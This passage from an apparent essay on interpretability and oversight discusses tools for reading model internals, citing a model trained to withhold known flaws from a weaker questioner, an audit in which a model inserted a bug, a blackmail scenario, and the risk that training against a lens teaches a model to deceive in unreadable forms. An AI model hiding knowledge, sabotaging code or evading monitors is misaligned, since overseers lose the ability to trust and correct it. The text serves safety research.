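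Ten rounds of questioning by the weaker model still extracted none of the hard flaws from this model, though the same questioning had extracted between 31% and 57% of them from models built with other methods. Brief training on the weaker model's answers raised this model's share to only 7.8%, but further training soon overcame its resistance. The hard flaws still appeared in the model's chain of thought about as often as before, so it had not lost the knowledge.

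Finke and colleagues hid the chain of thought from the evaluator. Anyone able to read it would have found the flaws, but the researchers expect future models to be able to do such reasoning without writing it down. They did not test methods that read a model's internals, and they acknowledge that these may succeed. Their model can therefore serve as a harder test, with known answers, for Activation Oracles and similar tools, but their work does not yet show how well those tools will do.

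### Learning new concepts from a model

Most of these tools look for things that people already have words for. In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) used the internals of AlphaZero to teach people something new. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and plays far better than any person.

Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that distinguish the moves it preferred from the alternatives it rejected. They kept patterns that were uncommon in human games and that another network could learn from examples. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated these patterns. After studying AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, all four did better on new ones.

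The experiment had only four players, and practice with unusual positions may account for some of their improvement. The conditions were also favourable, because an engine can check whether a chess move is good and the students were among the best players in the world. Still, the experiment is relevant to the claim that teaching people what a model has learned may take too much effort. People can learn some of what gradient descent finds from examples, without a full explanation in words. We don't yet know how much of a model's knowledge they could learn this way, or how much effort it would take.

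### How far to trust evidence from internals

Anthropic invited outside researchers to comment on the Jacobian lens. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, includes a response from Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind. Nanda reports that he repeated the main findings on an openly available model. He expects the lens to be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses. He does not expect it to flag everything important, and he expects many false alarms, either from errors in the method or people misreading its output. He says hardly any existing tool for reading a model's internals does better.

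An imperfect tool can still be worth using. In the earlier example, people don't understand 600 of the plans, and 20 of those are harmful. If a tool flagged 15 of the harmful plans and wrongly flagged 10% of the good ones, people who refused only the flagged plans would keep 522 of the 580 good ones but also approve five harmful ones.

Those five might be tolerable if the plans were a random sample, but an AI that searches for highly rated plans will tend to find whatever the tool misses, just as it finds whatever the evaluator misses. And if developers penalise a model during training whenever the lens shows "fake", the model may stop deceiving people, or it may continue in a form the lens can't read. Developers can avoid this by using the tool only to inspect finished models, but then it can't help supply the training signal.

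Researchers also can't easily tell how much a tool misses, because nobody has a complete record of what a model knows. They can measure the tool's performance on models with secrets they planted, but a planted secret may be easier to find than knowledge a model acquired in ordinary training.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has raised the concern that evidence from a model's internals alone, even when read correctly, may not convince the people who have to act on it. A company is more likely to delay a valuable product after its model has been caught sabotaging something than after a researcher points to a pattern of activations.

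A reading can often lead to more convincing evidence. In the audit of Opus 4.6, someone who saw "fake" could compare the code before and after the model's change and find the inserted bug. In the blackmail scenario, the intervention produced behaviour that anyone could read. This won't work for a perfectly concealed theft in the vault, where there is nothing else to find. The owner would have to judge how far to trust the tool by its record on cases that people could check.

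### Assistants that read internals

Human evaluators can't inspect a large model's internals without help. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, has about 2.3 million neurons. At one minute per neuron, a person would need about 38,000 hours, or about 6,400 six-hour days, to look at each one once. The council officer needed help with the flood report for the same reason.

AI assistants could provide this help, and some of their training doesn't depend on human judgment. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained a model to describe what makes individual neurons fire. To score a description, a second model uses it to predict when the neuron will fire, and a program compares the predictions with the neuron's actual activity. The trained model had 8 billion parameters and described neurons better than GPT-4, which is much more capable in general. So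 an assistant may be able to read a model's internals well even if it is less capable overall than that model. However, an assistant trained this way could learn to write descriptions that suit the second model instead of ones that inform people.

Evaluators could combine such assistants with critics and debate. Suppose an assistant examines the model that wrote the flood report and finds "invented" among the lens readings at the point where page 171 gives the wall's height. A critic could send the officer to that page to compare the figure with the surveyor's table. In a debate about the vault, Bob might claim that the reporter's answer depends on the finished video rather than on the diamond's predicted location. The judge could ask for an experiment that changes one and leaves the other alone, then see whether the answer changes. The judge may find the result easy to understand even if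 the right experiment was very hard to find.

Strengthening the evaluator is therefore compatible with reading the model's internals. The internals can provide facts that even the most careful reading of the output could not reveal, and AI assistance can put those facts into a form that a person can check.

However, an assistant that reports on a model's internals is itself a reporter, and if its training rewards explanations that people find convincing, it may learn to produce those whether or not they are true. Predicting when neurons fire or what an intervention will do avoids this problem, because the predictions can be checked against the model's actual behaviour. But there is no comparable check on whether a large set of such findings shows that "the diamond is still in the vault". Supporters of this approach hope to break complex properties down into simpler ones that can each be verified.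 That would require a decomposition that a person can follow, which might not exist for a model whose concepts don't match human ones.
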